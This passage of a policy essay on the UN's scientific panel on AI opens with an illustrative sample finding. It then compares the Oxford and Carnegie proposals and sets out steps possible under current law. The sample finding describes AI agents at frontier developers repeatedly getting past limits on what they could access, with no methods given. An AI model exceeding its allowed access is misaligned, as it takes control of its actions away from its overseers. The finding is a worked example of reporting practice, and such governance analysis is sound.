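> In 2027, AI agents working inside frontier developers repeatedly got past limits on what they could access. All five developers completed the standard form, and two each reported more than 20 serious incidents. The American and British institutes picked 24 incidents at random and read the full records of 20. One developer withheld the other four records, citing security. The institutes agreed with the developer's severity rating in 17 of the 20 cases. Three panel members read the institutes' notes, but no panel member read the original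 records. The panel has left out the methods the agents used, because attackers could copy them. The three members who read about the methods think the methods make the risk look somewhat worse. The panel has high confidence that such incidents happened at more than one developer, but low confidence that the count is complete, because two developers monitor only some of their agents. The evidence does not show whether more capable agents would do greater harm. Two members dissent because they believe that most of these incidents were ordinary security failures and that the finding wrongly blames the agents.

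The second and third paragraphs follow the practice in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which explains what non-public material the reviewers used.

The sentence about more capable agents follows the September brief on the OpenAI incident from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In the brief, the panel separates what happened from what might happen later. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

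The dissent addresses a criticism of the UN panel's July report. The report presents a "broad consensus" and notes that members need not endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which points members disputed. Tucker and colleagues, writing in Tech Policy Press, argue that disagreement is normal among forty experts and that a scientific panel is valuable because it makes that disagreement visible.

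Using the same format for every report would make omissions easier to spot. A panel that did not want to annoy a developer could still soften its wording, but readers would notice if the paragraph on withheld records were missing. They should also be suspicious if every finding comes with moderate confidence and no dissent.

### How the Oxford and Carnegie proposals differ

Two groups of researchers suggested structures before the UN set up its panel. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, a paper from Oxford, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a council of 40 member states above a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government. The council could change the experts' wording by a two-thirds majority, and any state could add a footnote of dissent. The council would also have to approve the final report by consensus or, failing that, by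 a two-thirds majority, so 14 of the 40 states could apparently block it.

Letting governments vote on the report might make them take it more seriously, but it would be risky for findings about a few powerful companies, whose home governments could lobby other states for votes. The UN gave its panel full discretion over the text. The UN was less strict about industry ties than the Oxford proposal, since some of the panel's members work for large technology companies.

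The Oxford proposal has no channel for confidential data. Companies would instead sit on an advisory council that meets at least three times a year. Morse and colleagues think regular meetings may lead developers to share more, which is plausible, but a company would still choose what to share. Morse and colleagues also suggest that the UK's AI institute help lead the working group on risk, which is closer to the illustrative design. The institute would keep its expertise and experience after individual experts left.

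*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one with governments every few years, and independent scientists outside the UN would write a yearly one on advanced AI. The paper warned that a purely scientific process under the UN might weaken the content on risks without gaining the political legitimacy that governments' involvement brings. The UN panel is fairly close to what the paper warned against, though the separate International AI Safety Report has continued.

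Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries could pass confidential information from companies to scientists, and thought national AI institutes were well placed to do this. The intermediaries could "filter, aggregate, and anonymize" sensitive data before publication. But adding up the figures and removing the names may not be enough to protect confidentiality, as the example of the total of 80 for five developers shows.

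They also rated the network of national institutes as weak on global inclusiveness, because it had few members, mostly from wealthy countries. A hub run by those institutes would have the same weakness, and China might not take part. Letting a panel with members from every region choose the questions would help a little, but most countries would still depend on evidence that a few governments had collected.

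### What could start under existing law

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could publish a proper list of gaps now. Its mandate allows it to issue short reports on single subjects, and it has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states. The list could come out before the panel's next annual report, which the panel says will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

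Institutes and willing developers could also test the form on invented incidents. Four developers have already accepted a similar process from METR, which tentatively planned another round for late 2026. The institutes could sign memoranda on how they would protect one another's files.

Some real data will come from California's first annual report on critical safety incidents, which is due to the legislature on January 1, 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official listing.

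Other parts need legislation. Congress would have to act before an American institute could require developers to complete the form. California would probably need to change its law before it could send confidential reports to a foreign institute, and the EU would have to check whether its secrecy rules allow this. Each participating country would also need to protect the hub's files from public-records requests.

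The Irving Fisher Committee warns that when authorities share data without a clear legal basis, some may know less than others, which can be "disastrous in crisis situations".

The panel's mandate also excludes military uses of AI, which the panel interprets as including the military side of chemical and biological misuse. The institutes could collect evidence on those subjects that the panel could not use. Changing the mandate would take a new General Assembly resolution.

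The panel would need a treaty only to bind governments themselves, for example to keep supplying data during a dispute or to admit another country's inspectors. Without one, the United States could withdraw its institute at any time, and the panel could do little except tell the public.
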